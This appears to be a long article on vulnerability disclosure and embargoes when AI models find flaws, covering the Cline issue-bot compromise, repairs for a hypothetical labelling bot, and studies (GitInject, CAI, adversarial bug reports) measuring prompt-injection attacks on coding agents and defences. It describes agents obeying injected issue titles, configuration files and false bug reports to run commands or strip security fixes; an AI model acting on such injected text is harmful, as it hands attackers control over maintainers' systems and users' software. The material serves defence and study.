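The time limits in the last two rows cover different periods. The kernel's week covers only the distribution of a finished fix, and the developers accept only testing and the coordination of large rollouts as reasons for delay. On linux-distros, the 14 days can run out before anybody has written a fix, so the kernel's security team strongly recommends that reporters contact that list only after the maintainers of the affected code have accepted one.

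On August 24, 2026, the security firm Wiz reported serious flaws in PHP, the language in which much of the web is written. According to Wiz's timeline, which Willison reproduced, PHP's developers acknowledged the report on September 21, and patched versions followed on October 21. The process took 58 days, well inside a 90-day limit, but the first 28 passed without an acknowledgement. Wiz had found the first flaw with the help of commercially available AI models, so other people could have been examining the same code with the same tools during those 28 days.

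### The chance that somebody else finds it

Suppose there is a fixed chance *r* each day that someone else finds the flaw. The chance that someone else finds it within *n* days is then 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, the same formula as for repeated attempts at an attack. The two daily rates below are illustrative assumptions.

| Length of the embargo | At 0.5% a day | At 3% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3% | 19% |
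| 14 days | 7% | 35% |
| 45 days | 20% | 75% |
| 90 days | 36% | 94% |

If the chance of someone else finding the flaw is 0.5% a day, a 90-day embargo will probably end before anyone does. At 3% a day, someone else will almost certainly find it within the 90 days, though a seven-day embargo still has about a four in five chance of ending first.

Maintainers' experience gives a rough idea of which rate is realistic. Bagnall estimated that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. He gave no period, but the rate would be about 0.45% a day if the repeats came over 90 days, and about 1.3% a day if they came over 30. Repeats seem to come faster for the Linux kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains its stable releases, wrote that different groups report the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. These figures leave out attackers and anyone else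 who finds a flaw but doesn't report it.

Another finder may not be hostile. If one in ten were, the 3% daily rate would mean a 0.3% daily chance of a hostile discovery, or 24% over 90 days and 2% over a week. The constant rate is also a simplification. When a new model comes out, many people may scan the same code within a few days, which would put much of the danger at the start, where even a short embargo can't avoid it.

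A high rate is a reason to keep an embargo short, but it doesn't by itself justify having none, because publication raises the chance that attackers know about the flaw from 2% or 24% in this example to nearly 100% on the first day. Immediate publication makes users safer only if it speeds up the repair or lets them protect themselves in the meantime. An early warning would help anyone who runs the issue bot, because they can switch it off in a minute, but the owner of a phone that contains a flawed copy of curl can do very little with one.

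### The argument for giving up embargoes

Jeremy Stanley, who helps lead OpenStack's vulnerability team, started the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on April 28, 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that other people could easily find any flaw that a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

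The next day Stanley also gave practical reasons. The flood of private reports was causing more accidents that broke embargoes. Overworked developers were turning to public AI services for help with flaws that were still secret. If the team published a report as soon as it arrived, a much larger part of the community could work on it.

Bachmeyer (2026) agreed with him that projects should consider flaws found by language models "already publicly known", since a model that helps an honest researcher can also help a criminal. Willy Tarreau, who created HAProxy, a program that distributes traffic among servers, and maintains stable versions of Linux, thought delay had become the greater danger. Embargoes "now play against security", Tarreau (2026) wrote in the thread, because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He argued that a determined person can find it by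 running a small model several times. He removes unneeded details from the description of a fix, then merges and releases the fix.

Linux then made this a rule. In May, during a discussion of new documentation, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, proposed treating any security bug found with ordinary AI tools as public. Tarreau (2026) replied, in *Documentation*, that this was "only 99.9% true", because a skilled person might have guided the tool to a bug nobody else would find. But the kernel's security team had seen up to three reports of one issue within two days, and most reporters who believed they had done something exceptional were wrong. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the instructions that came with Linux 7.1 require people to treat a bug as public if AI helped them find it.

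Under the rule, the only thing reporters must not publish is the reproducer, the kernel project's term for a working demonstration. They say that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

Torvalds also called handling AI-detected bugs on private lists "a waste of time for everybody involved", an objection that doesn't depend on how quickly other people find a flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost unmanageable* explains that reporters can't see what others have already sent, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier. According to the kernel's instructions, a small closed group is also less likely to produce the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can test less.

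In June, Valsorda extended the argument from embargoes to the whole arrangement between reporters and maintainers. He wrote that language models are now as good as almost any security researcher and that maintainers and attackers can both run them. He expected openly available models to catch up with the best ones within one to three months. An outsider's report is then worth no more than the output of the maintainers' own scan, and the scarce skill is telling which findings are real. A few days earlier, he had thought curl went too far by suspending its reporting channels for a month. By the time he wrote the article, he could no longer argue that answering such reports was the best use of a maintainer's time.

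### Probes within ten minutes

In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, opened a public pull request to fix a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml language. The flaw let visitors request files outside a website's shared folder. Within about ten minutes, his own site was receiving attempts at this kind of attack. Madhavapeddy (2026) added in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that his AI agents could find the flaw when he told them only roughly what it was about. According to Willison, one model refused the task and Madhavapeddy switched to another.

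The requests in his log are weaker evidence than they look, because automated programs try this sort of attack on public websites all the time and some would probably have arrived anyway. The requests matched the pattern of the flaw, which makes it more likely that somebody was watching the repository, but nobody has identified the sender. His test with the agents is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on who sent the requests. A control in which agents look for a made-up flaw would make it even stronger.

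In a post the next day, Madhavapeddy concluded that this throws embargoes "out the window", since knowing that a bug exists now matters more than having the fix. His evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that partial secrecy, such as a public hint that a security release is on its way, has lost its value. The requests arrived after he had made the fix public but before he had released a new version. Preparing the fix in private and publishing it together with the release would have closed that gap, and that requires an embargo.

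### The replies in favour of secrecy

Much of the evidence against embargoes comes from well-known software. Lucas Holt, who works on a small operating system called MidnightBSD, pointed out in the oss-security thread that a model's ability to find a flaw doesn't mean anyone is looking for it. Large projects are scanned widely, but small ones may not be. Holt (2026) asked for a few days rather than the 90 others demand, because a hobbyist with a day job can't patch during working hours and still has to test the fix. He also asked reporters who publish to include a possible patch. His argument applies to most LLM pipelines, which are closer in size to the issue bot than to Linux.

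Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. Dahlman distinguished a flaw found by running a small model on a desktop computer from one that costs Anthropic "tens of thousands of dollars worth of tokens" to find. A rule based only on whether AI was involved treats both alike. He added that models have become much better at finding flaws than at writing secure fixes. He also said that publishing early interrupts maintainers without giving them more time, and he wanted to reserve such interruptions for real emergencies.

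Bagnall mainly argued that models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack. If that takes minutes, everyone who ships the software needs to have the fix ready at the same time, which makes coordination more valuable. His argument is about the last days of an embargo, when a fix exists, so it is compatible with Tarreau's objection to long delays before then.

Valsorda notes that attackers also have to sort real findings from false ones, but this can be used to argue against his conclusion. Anthropic's scanner flagged 45 vulnerabilities in curl, of which the maintainers confirmed five. An attacker with the same list would have to work out which were real, and a public report confirmed by the maintainers would save them that work. An embargo can therefore still keep attackers from learning which findings are real, even if it may no longer hide the findings themselves.

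Publishing private reports may also drive reporters away. A participant writing as ROI AI (2026) complained in the thread that OpenStack had made a serious report public, and said they would not have reported it had they known this would happen. The writer used the sales address of an AI company, and Bachmeyer suspected a marketing bot. The complaint is still reasonable, because a reporter who chose a private form expects privacy. A project that plans to publish reports should say so in its security policy. Bachmeyer answered that embargoes take work, which can delay the patch, and that a duplicate report is a reason to abandon secrecy and move faster.

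The sides disagree less than their language suggests. Stanley finally told colleagues to avoid embargoes "unless necessary", and he kept the 90-day maximum. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, noted that the developers of the Linux kernel and of three internet name server programs seemed to share Stanley's doubts. Curl's maintainers now keep only the worst flaws private, and in *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urges other projects to do the same.

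A few days of secrecy, with the demonstration kept private, seems about right for a flaw that an ordinary AI tool found in widely scanned code. Several weeks is easier to justify for a small project or a hosted service, provided somebody is working on the fix.

### Pasting secret details into AI services

In the original message, Stanley also worried that a secret flaw could surface in somebody else's conversation with an AI service. Developers use language models to write fixes and advisories, and the companies behind public AI services may train later models on what users type. Bachmeyer thought that projects should assume any use of a cloud service breaks an embargo, and should allow only models that run on their own machines. He argued that if developers routinely discussed secret flaws with cloud services, criminals would have a strong reason to break into those services.

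Training is probably too slow to expose a flaw during most embargoes. Colleagues told Stanley that new data takes around six months to reach a public model, twice as long as his team's longest embargo, though he didn't trust the delay to stay that long. Some business contracts also promise that the provider won't train on a customer's prompts. If a researcher found the flaw with a cloud model, the provider has already processed the details, so the maintainers add less risk by asking the same service for a fix.

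Tools that act on a developer's machine are a more immediate risk. Dahlman cited Cursor's coding agent, which at the time could read files without asking for confirmation. An agent with access to both a secret report and the internet is vulnerable to the attacks such reports describe. Maintainers who want a model's help during an embargo can use a local model or an account whose terms rule out training on their data. They should also keep the report away from any agent that reads text written by strangers. Reporters can ask in their first message how the project uses models with embargoed reports.

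### Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that developers add to editors such as Visual Studio Code. Its makers report more than five million installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up an issue bot much like the hypothetical one. When anyone opened an issue, a workflow put the issue's title into a prompt for Anthropic's Claude, which could run shell commands. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could write a title that made Claude install a program the attacker had chosen.

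The issue workflow's own keys were fairly harmless. Most of the danger came from the cache it shared with other jobs, a store of downloaded components that GitHub keeps for a project's workflows to reuse. An attacker inside the issue workflow could replace components that the nightly release job would later load, and so steal the keys Cline used to publish new versions. Those keys were for test releases but could also publish ordinary ones. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) therefore describes a path from the title of an issue to the computers of everyone who updated Cline.

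Khan filed a private report on GitHub and emailed Cline's security address on January 1, 2026, but got no answer to either. On January 8, after another researcher had asked Cline's team for help on its chat server, Khan wrote to one of the developers. He messaged the chief executive on X on January 18, then emailed again on February 7 and received a ticket number. On February 9, 39 days after his first report, he published the full details. About 30 minutes later, the maintainers merged a change that removed the vulnerable workflow, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), an investigation Michael Bargury carried out with an AI tool.

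By then somebody else had used the flaw. Khan had tested his attack on a copy of Cline's repository, but the copy was public, and so were the issues containing his test instructions. At 03:51 UTC on January 28, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation opened an issue with a similar title in the real repository. It closed the issue within minutes and renamed it "user error". Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly release job failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of the cache-tampering tool he had published.

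On February 10, Cline replied to Khan that it had removed the workflow and replaced the relevant keys. The same day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working keys for Cline, and he forwarded it to the company. Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked all the old keys, had found no unauthorised releases and saw no need for users to act. It also called its response time to his first report "unacceptable".

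Cline had in fact deleted the wrong token (a key for publishing software) and left the exposed one active. On February 17 someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, modified to also install OpenClaw. The tampered version was available for about eight hours before Cline released a replacement, marked the bad version as deprecated and revoked the right token. OpenClaw is a legitimate agent, and the AI Incident Database records that Cline reported no evidence that user data had been exposed. Even so, people who updated got a program they hadn't asked for that can run commands on their computers.

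Several links in this story are inferences, some stronger than others:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Khan reported the flaw on January 1 | Known. Cline acknowledged the date |
| Someone attacked Cline's repository on January 28 | Known. Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity |
| The attacker got the idea from Khan's test copy | Probable. Khan confirmed that the copy was public, and the attack used the same invented name for a helper program |
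| The January attack captured the publishing token | Probable. The nightly job failed suspiciously afterwards, but the attacker's code is gone, and Khan was not certain how the intruder got in |
| The attacker sent the anonymous email and published version 2.3.0 | Plausible. Nobody has identified the person |
| The release used a token that Cline had failed to revoke | Known. Cline admitted it |
| The attacker wanted only to demonstrate the flaw | Uncertain. The added program was legitimate, and the account had just tested a repository that another company had set up for bug hunters |

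The attack on the issue bot came 12 days before Khan's article, and anyone who learned of the flaw from the article had only about half an hour to exploit it before the workflow disappeared. Publication is therefore unlikely to have caused the theft of the token, although it may have prompted the thief to use it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) makes publication look like the cause because it dates the exploitation to the tampered release, eight days after the article.

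All four premises failed or nearly failed here. The general technique was public, and the test copy probably gave away the rest. No fix was coming while nobody read the reports. Users had nothing to install, because the fix was a change to Cline's own workflow, and for 39 days they had no warning that would have let them pause updates. If Khan had published after two weeks and Cline had reacted as quickly as it did, the workflow would have been gone 13 days before the January attack. That is hindsight, and an earlier article might have attracted a different attacker. But long secrecy is of little use when maintainers can remove a flaw in half an hour, because most of the delay comes from getting their attention.

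### When nobody answers

Silence has many causes, and only some are neglect. PHP's developers took four weeks to acknowledge a report and then produced a coordinated fix. A GitHub notification may never have reached anyone, or the repository's only administrator may be on holiday. A reporter can allow for this without waiting indefinitely:

1. **Send the report again after a week.** The kernel's instructions use the same interval and ask people who resend a report to copy in the central security team. The second message should mention the first and ask only for confirmation that somebody has read it.
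2. **Try other people.** These include developers who have recently merged changes, the company's support desk, and anyone who knows the maintainers. A public request for a security contact, without details, is another option.
3. **Bring in someone with more influence.** The CERT Coordination Center can contact the maintainers and, if necessary, publish a notice itself. For a flaw like Cline's, the supplier of the shared action and the marketplaces that distribute the product may also have contacts who answer.
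4. **Name a date.** Khan's timeline does not mention one in any of his messages. A date gives maintainers a reason to open the report this week, and lets them object before it is too late.
5. **Publish a notice that lets users protect themselves.**

For the issue bot, the message with the date could read as follows. The details are invented.

> On November 23 I reported privately that an issue opened by a stranger can make the labelling bot close other people's issues. I wrote again on November 30 and have had no reply. On December 21 I plan to publish a notice advising people to switch the bot off. If you tell me you are working on a fix, I am happy to agree on a later date. If I see signs that someone is using the flaw, I will publish sooner and tell you first.

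Four weeks is a judgement for this case, where the bot's maintainers can restrict the connector in an afternoon and users can switch the bot off without losing much. If users had to replace a component inside other products, six weeks or even 90 days would be easier to defend. Signs of an attack should shorten any of these periods. Khan routinely checked Cline's jobs after his report, and failures like those of early February are a good reason to publish within a day or two, because by then secrecy mainly keeps victims from learning about the danger.

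The notice should start with what users can do. On February 9, Khan advised people to turn off automatic updates for Cline and avoid new versions of its command-line program until the company had dealt with the risk. Anyone still following that advice on February 17 escaped the tampered release. Cline had wrongly assured users six days earlier that no action was needed. The notice should also name the affected versions and settings. It can leave out the attack text, because people don't need it to switch something off.

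A fix should not wait for a CVE identifier either. In August 2026 rclone's maintainer said that GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign one, up from two or three days, and that he was releasing fixes with a placeholder instead.

Maintainers who ignored every private message may well reply within an hour of the public notice. The reporter should then work with them as if they had answered the first message, help them test the fix, and ask which keys they have replaced and how they checked that the old ones no longer work. Khan had warned Cline that its old keys might still work, and after the tampered release the company wrote to him that he had been right.

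## Proposing the fix as a pull request

A reporter who has traced a flaw through the code often knows how to fix it, and the usual way to offer a fix to an open-source project is a pull request. On a public repository, anyone can read a pull request as soon as it is open. The changed lines show where the flaw is, and often how to exploit it, while users are still running the old version. The reporter therefore needs a way to send the fix to the maintainers privately.

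### Private fork, attached patch or open pull request

On GitHub, a temporary private fork suits most unpublished flaws because the maintainers can review the change line by line in private. It works best for small fixes, since all parts of a fix must go into a single pull request to the fork's main branch, and a conflict with newer code blocks the merge. The project's automated tests can't run in the fork, so the reporter should run them on a private machine and include the results in the pull request's description.

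A patch is a text file that lists the lines to remove and add. Reporters can attach one to a private report, including one sent by email. The Linux kernel's developers ask for a tested fix in a form they can merge immediately, and they credit its author. In their experience, even a wrong fix saves time because it helps them understand the bug. They want everything in plain text, partly because people sometimes open formatted reports in online viewers, which could expose a secret.

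The remaining option is an open pull request with a neutral description, such as "Validate connector input". This hides very little, because an attacker can read the changed lines or ask a language model what they prevent. Madhavapeddy's fix to the cohttp library had a similar weakness, since it was publicly visible before a repaired version existed. A neutral description is still good practice because it doesn't explain how to exploit the flaw, but it can't replace an embargo.

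| Situation | Suitable route |
|---|---|
| Unpublished flaw in a GitHub project that accepts private reports | Private fork |
| Unpublished flaw in a project that takes reports by email | Patch attached to the report |
| Flaw already public, or attackers already using it | Open pull request, immediately |
| Security policy that asks for public handling of this kind of flaw | Open pull request, without the demonstration |
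| General invitation to send pull requests, but no security policy | Public request for a security contact, without details, before sending anything |
| No answer to several private messages | Open pull request on the announced date, with the notice to users |

Projects that write "pull requests welcome" usually have features and ordinary bugs in mind, so a reporter shouldn't read that as permission to publish a security fix. A reporter can propose the fix in public if the project's security policy asks for openness. Curl, for example, now takes low- and medium-severity reports in public, and the kernel's developers treat bugs found with AI as public. They also release fixes for publicly known bugs at once, since attackers can already find out about those bugs.

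If the issue bot runs only in the project's own repository, attackers can exploit what an open pull request reveals only until a maintainer merges it. The reporter could privately ask a maintainer to be ready to merge, or let the maintainer make the change directly. If other projects have installed the bot, each remains vulnerable until it updates, which is a much stronger reason to prepare the fix in private.

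### A repair for the issue bot

The repair should assume that a stranger will sometimes control what the model outputs. The bot's job is to choose a label, so the connector needs to accept only a label:

```python
ALLOWED = {"bug", "documentation", "question"}

def run_action(answer, issue_number):
    label = answer.strip().lower()
    if label in ALLOWED:
        add_label(issue_number, label)
```

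The function ignores any answer not on the list, including a request to close an issue. The issue number comes from GitHub's record of the event that started the bot. If the model supplied that number, a stranger could relabel somebody else's issue, as in the example workflow that Google had to correct.

If a later version of the bot also gives the model a shell, as Cline's workflow did, the maintainers should remove the shell, because choosing a label doesn't require running commands. If the model needs information such as the project's list of components, ordinary code can fetch it and add it to the prompt.

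The part of the bot that calls the model should have read-only credentials. Attaching a label requires permission to edit issues, because GitHub has no permission for labelling alone, so the maintainers can split the bot into two jobs. The first reads the issue, calls the model and passes on its answer. The second contains no model, runs the function above and has the credentials to edit issues. An injected sentence can influence the first job, but that job can't edit issues.

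Limiting who can start the bot is effective but inconvenient, because the maintainers want it to sort strangers' issues. They could let it run automatically for people whose contributions they have already accepted and start it manually for everyone else. The extra work makes sense for an agent that edits code, but not for a bot that can only attach a label.

The bot should share nothing with the jobs that publish new versions. Cline's attacker could use an injection in an issue title to reach the release job because the bot and that job used the same cache. Separate caches, separate keys and, ideally, a separate repository for releases would have prevented this even if the injection still worked.

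Any action beyond labelling should wait for a maintainer's approval. The approval screen should show the exact action, such as "close issue 212", and the software should then do exactly that. Maintainers should not have to approve every label, because they would soon click without reading.

### How much these restrictions help

Isbarov and colleagues built *GitInject*, a framework that provides measurements for several of these restrictions. For each run, it creates a new GitHub repository, installs a real workflow with an AI agent, submits the attack as an outsider would and lets GitHub run the workflow. It then checks what the agent did and deletes the repository. The researchers tried eleven attacks on workflows using agents from four providers, with five runs of each.

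The researchers compared three existing simulators with results from real execution in 69 cases, 14 of which were successful attacks. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of the 14, and the other two missed all of them. Some attacks depended on details that the simulators lacked, such as an access key that GitHub's download component leaves on the machine. A reporter who tests a fix against a simplified imitation of the workflow could miss attacks for the same reason.

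To test defences, Isbarov and colleagues used the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and checked whether the agents could still complete five ordinary review tasks:

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not store GitHub's access key with the code | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
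| Remove Markdown files, including instructions for agents, from the downloaded code | 3 | 4 |
| The three changes above together | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| The three changes and the author limit together | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

Not storing the key takes one line and had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason not to do it. Restricting tools stopped the tested key thefts, but it didn't help when the attack persuaded the agent to overlook a dangerous change, because that requires no tools. One attack made the agent process and write a lot of text, which cost the project's owner $1.11 per pull request.

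The zero for trusted authors was inevitable, because all nine attacks came from outsiders and the rule refuses to serve outsiders. In the last row, the count is nine because the attacks could still corrupt the agent's review. But the agent could no longer merge the change by itself, a real reduction in harm that the count leaves out.

Isbarov and colleagues studied fully automatic workflows, so they did not test human approval. They point out that a maintainer can block every attack by refusing to start the agent, but that agreeing to start it restores the exposure. This limit does not apply to approval of each consequential action, as proposed for the issue bot, because that approval comes after the injection and can still stop its effects.

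### Why filtering phrases is weaker

Rejecting issues that contain phrases like those in the attack leaves the dangerous permission in place. Such a filter is quick to write and stops the reporter's demonstration, but an attacker can still exploit the permission by rewording, translating or encoding the sentence to get past it. The filter may also block honest users, including anyone who opens an issue to discuss prompt injection.

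Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is an open-source framework for agents that look for security flaws in other people's systems. These agents read pages from servers that may be hostile, and they can run shell commands. Per Mannermaa Rynning found that a malicious page could take over such an agent and reported the flaw to the project. The repair relied partly on filters. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe the flaw and its repair, and link to a pull request in CAI's public repository.

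CAI had already marked text from servers as data, and the agent obeyed it anyway. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the model took the marking as a sign that the text was trustworthy. Their repair has four layers:

1. The agent can work in a container, an isolated environment that limits the damage if an attack succeeds.
2. The tool that fetches web pages looks for known injection patterns and labels everything else as external data.
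3. The software refuses to save scripts that decode and run hidden commands.
4. Further checks, some using pattern matching and some using a model, examine what goes into the agent and the commands that come out.

The researchers ran 14 variants of the attack ten times each. Before the fix, 128 of the 140 attempts (91%) succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. None succeeded after the fix. The checks added about 12 milliseconds of delay, and processor use rose from 23.4% to 25.1%.

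The 140 attempts used the same 14 variants as before, so the result shows that the repair stops the attacks its developers knew about, but it is much weaker evidence that the repair stops new ones. The 95% Wilson interval for the new success rate, 0% to 2.7%, would apply to future attacks only if the attempts were a random sample of them. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile and expect new model abilities to open ways around it. They also don't report separate results for each layer, so the figures don't show how much the container contributed.

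Filters are easier to justify in CAI than in the issue bot. CAI tests other systems, so it has to run commands and read hostile pages. Its developers can't remove either ability, so they can only contain the agent and make attacks harder. The issue bot's maintainers can remove the shell and restrict the connector in an afternoon. After that, a filter may still be useful, for instance to reduce wrong labels.

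### What a good security pull request contains

A maintainer has to understand a security fix quickly and be sure that it changes nothing else. The pull request should therefore make one small change, without renaming variables or tidying nearby code. For the issue bot, one pull request could restrict the connector, and a later one could split the bot into two jobs. The first pull request, opened in the private fork, might have the following description, with invented details.

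> Title: Let the labelling bot attach only listed labels
>
> Change: The connector carried out any action in the model's answer. It now attaches one label from a fixed list to the issue that started the run, and ignores everything else.
>
> Tests: A new test sends 12 written answers to run_action, including requests to close issues and change files. Only the valid labels take effect. The full test suite passes on my machine. I also ran 59 trials with the text from the private report, and the bot closed nothing. In 47 of them, the model's answer still included a request to close issues, and the new issue stayed unlabelled.
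>
> Remaining risks: A stranger can still cause a wrong or missing label. Existing keys can still change files, so users should replace them.
>
> AI use: A coding agent drafted the test. I have read and run all of it.

The test with written answers is the regression test, which the project keeps and runs after later changes to check that the flaw hasn't returned. It needs no model and contains no injected text. The 59 trials are slower and cost money, so the project might repeat them only before a release or after changing models.

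Some repairs can't be tested without the model, for instance when a developer rewrites the operator's instructions. The number of trials then matters. By the formula for repeated attempts, a 95% chance of seeing an attack with success rate *p* work at least once takes at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) trials:

| Success rate to detect | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 24% | 11 |
| 5% | 59 |
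| 1% | 299 |

The attack on the bot originally worked 80% of the time, so if it failed twice in a row after the repair, that would be reasonable evidence that the repair had some effect. Two failures would not show that the repair was good enough, because the attack might still work 5% of the time. The tester should run enough trials to detect the lowest success rate that would still matter. If anyone can easily repeat the attack, that rate is far below 80%.

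The note on what is still exposed keeps users from assuming that the fix fully protects them. In the example, the old keys remain dangerous after the merge, and only the people who created them can replace them. A maintainer can copy the note almost unchanged into the instructions that come with the release.

After that, the decision belongs to the maintainers, who know which features people depend on and will have to look after the code for years. They may rewrite the fix, take only part of it, or remove the bot, as Cline did with its workflow. A reporter can point out a case that the maintainers' version misses, preferably with a failing test. If the maintainers reject the change and leave users in danger, the reporter can still publish a warning on the agreed date instead of arguing further in the pull request.

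### Projects' rules on AI-written fixes

Many reporters now have a coding agent write the repair, and projects differ widely in what they accept. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", a term for low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories, dating from July 2024 to July 2026. Some of the maintainers' reasons for closing them refer to these rules:

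| Project | Rule on generative AI |
|---|---|
| click, a library for command-line programs | Not allowed |
| transformers, a library for running models | Not allowed in a first contribution |
| pip-tools, which manages Python packages | No automatically submitted pull requests |
| typescript-eslint, a code checker | Allowed, but a person must write the description |
| freqtrade, a trading program | Allowed, but contributors must disclose it in the description |

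A contributor who followed freqtrade's rule when contributing to click would break click's rule, so contributors need to read each project's current contribution guide. When the guide doesn't mention AI, disclosing its use in one sentence takes little effort and saves the maintainer from guessing. If a project forbids AI-written code, a contributor can still report the flaw and describe the fix in words.

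In the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined, only 13.9% of contributors disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. These figures don't measure the rate for AI-written pull requests in general, because the sample includes only those that maintainers had marked as slop, and two projects supplied about 42% of it. Maintainers closed 117 of the sampled pull requests with no reason except that they looked AI-generated, so contributors can expect little benefit of the doubt.

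Rules about responsibility probably matter more than rules about tools. The Linux kernel's developers expect anyone who contacts the security team to be available to explain the findings and run more tests, and may abandon a report if the sender can't do this. In an April 2026 proposal for the kernel's instructions, Tarreau wrote that reports usually meet the required standard when the sender has verified both the issue and the proposed fix. A person who can't explain why a patch works should send the report without it.

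### How often maintainers accept agents' security fixes

Two studies examined security-related pull requests in the same collection of about 33,600 pull requests by coding agents from 2024 and 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by searching for keywords and checking the results by hand. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) used narrower keywords and had a model check the matches, which left 675.

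Siddiq and colleagues found that maintainers merged 61.5% of the security pull requests that were no longer open. Rabbi and colleagues report a lower figure, 52.4%, because they also count open pull requests. Excluding those, maintainers merged 354 of 573, or 61.8%, so the studies agree. Because both studies drew on the same collection, their agreement is more a check on their methods than independent confirmation.

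People did better in the same repositories. Maintainers merged 79.2% of security pull requests by human authors, and 77.3% of agents' pull requests on other subjects. The second gap is largely due to size. When Siddiq and colleagues grouped agents' pull requests by the length of the description, security made no detectable difference to the short and medium ones:

| Length of description | Security fixes merged | Other changes merged |
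|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Three-quarters of the security pull requests were in the group with the longest descriptions. This fits the advice to keep a fix small, but it doesn't prove that shortening a description would get a pull request merged. Long descriptions often accompany large changes, which maintainers have good reasons to be wary of. The change to the code should be small, but a longer description seems justified for a flaw that depends on a model, and the example for the issue bot is over 69 words.

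Maintainers often don't explain why they reject a pull request. Rabbi and colleagues studied 219 security pull requests that had been closed without merging, and 38.8% had no explanation. Another 12.3% were closed because they had been inactive for too long. The technical reasons included introducing bugs or breaking something other software relied on (10.5%), poor design (5.9%), and failing or insufficient tests (4.1%). Explicit distrust of AI-written code accounted for only 1.8%, though some of the unexplained closures may have had the same cause.

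Rabbi and colleagues found that, after allowing for other factors, agents' pull requests with test code had about half the odds of being merged as those without. They suggest that the agents' tests were noisy or unconvincing. A test for a security fix is persuasive if it fails on the old code and passes on the new. A contributor can check that in a minute before sending it.

A merged fix can still be unsafe. Rabbi and colleagues scanned the code before and after each change and found that 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%) introduced at least one security warning. More than a third of the warnings concerned inefficient search patterns, which an attacker can sometimes use to slow a program down, and 13% concerned command injection. Scanners raise false alarms, so the share with real flaws is probably lower. Even so, a contributor who uses an agent to fix an injection flaw should scan the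 result for new ones.

The data in both studies end in the summer of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025 (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). In the more recent GitHub and Microsoft pilot, where people checked every finding first, maintainers had fixed more than half of the reported flaws by mid-November. The merge rates from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to whether maintainers will merge a carefully checked fix today. Better agents can also send more fixes, each of which maintainers still have to review.

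### The project's own agents read the report

Many projects now have agents that sort issues, review pull requests or write patches. Security reports and pull requests are input to these agents, and an attacker can write either. A well-meaning reporter can also trigger the flaw by quoting the attack.

Isbarov and colleagues tested how where an instruction appears affects whether agents obey it. They put the same instructions either in a pull request's description or in a configuration file that the pull request added. Agents treat such files as guidance from the project. Excluding the attack that only runs up costs, six of nine models refused every instruction in descriptions and issues. Seven of the nine obeyed the instructions in configuration files, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

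Newer models may do better, and an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a moderate success rate. But the result gives contributors a reason to keep changes to agents' configuration files out of a security pull request, even changes that improve them. A maintainer who sees such a change alongside a security fix has good reason to be suspicious.

A false bug report can serve as an attack without containing text that looks like an instruction to a model. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) used a small, freely available model to write 51 false bug reports for copies of five well-known Python projects. Some complained that an earlier security fix had broken something and asked to have the fix removed. Others asked for changes that would leak secrets, or for useless work. The researchers gave the reports to SWE-agent, a program that writes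 patches from bug reports, which they ran with Claude Sonnet 4.

SWE-agent produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the 51 patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted. Thirteen of those 46 were useless work but did no direct damage. Of the 38 reports written to make the software insecure, 33 succeeded (87%), including 13 of the 14 written to get a security fix removed.

Przymus and colleagues then checked which defences would have noticed:

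| Defence | Reports or patches flagged, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Best filter on incoming reports, a general model with a custom prompt | 24 (47%) |
| PromptGuard, two versions of a small model trained to detect injections | 3 (6%) |
| The project's own tests | 12 (24%) |
| CodeQL, a code scanner | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot's review comments, all confidence levels | 30 (59%) |

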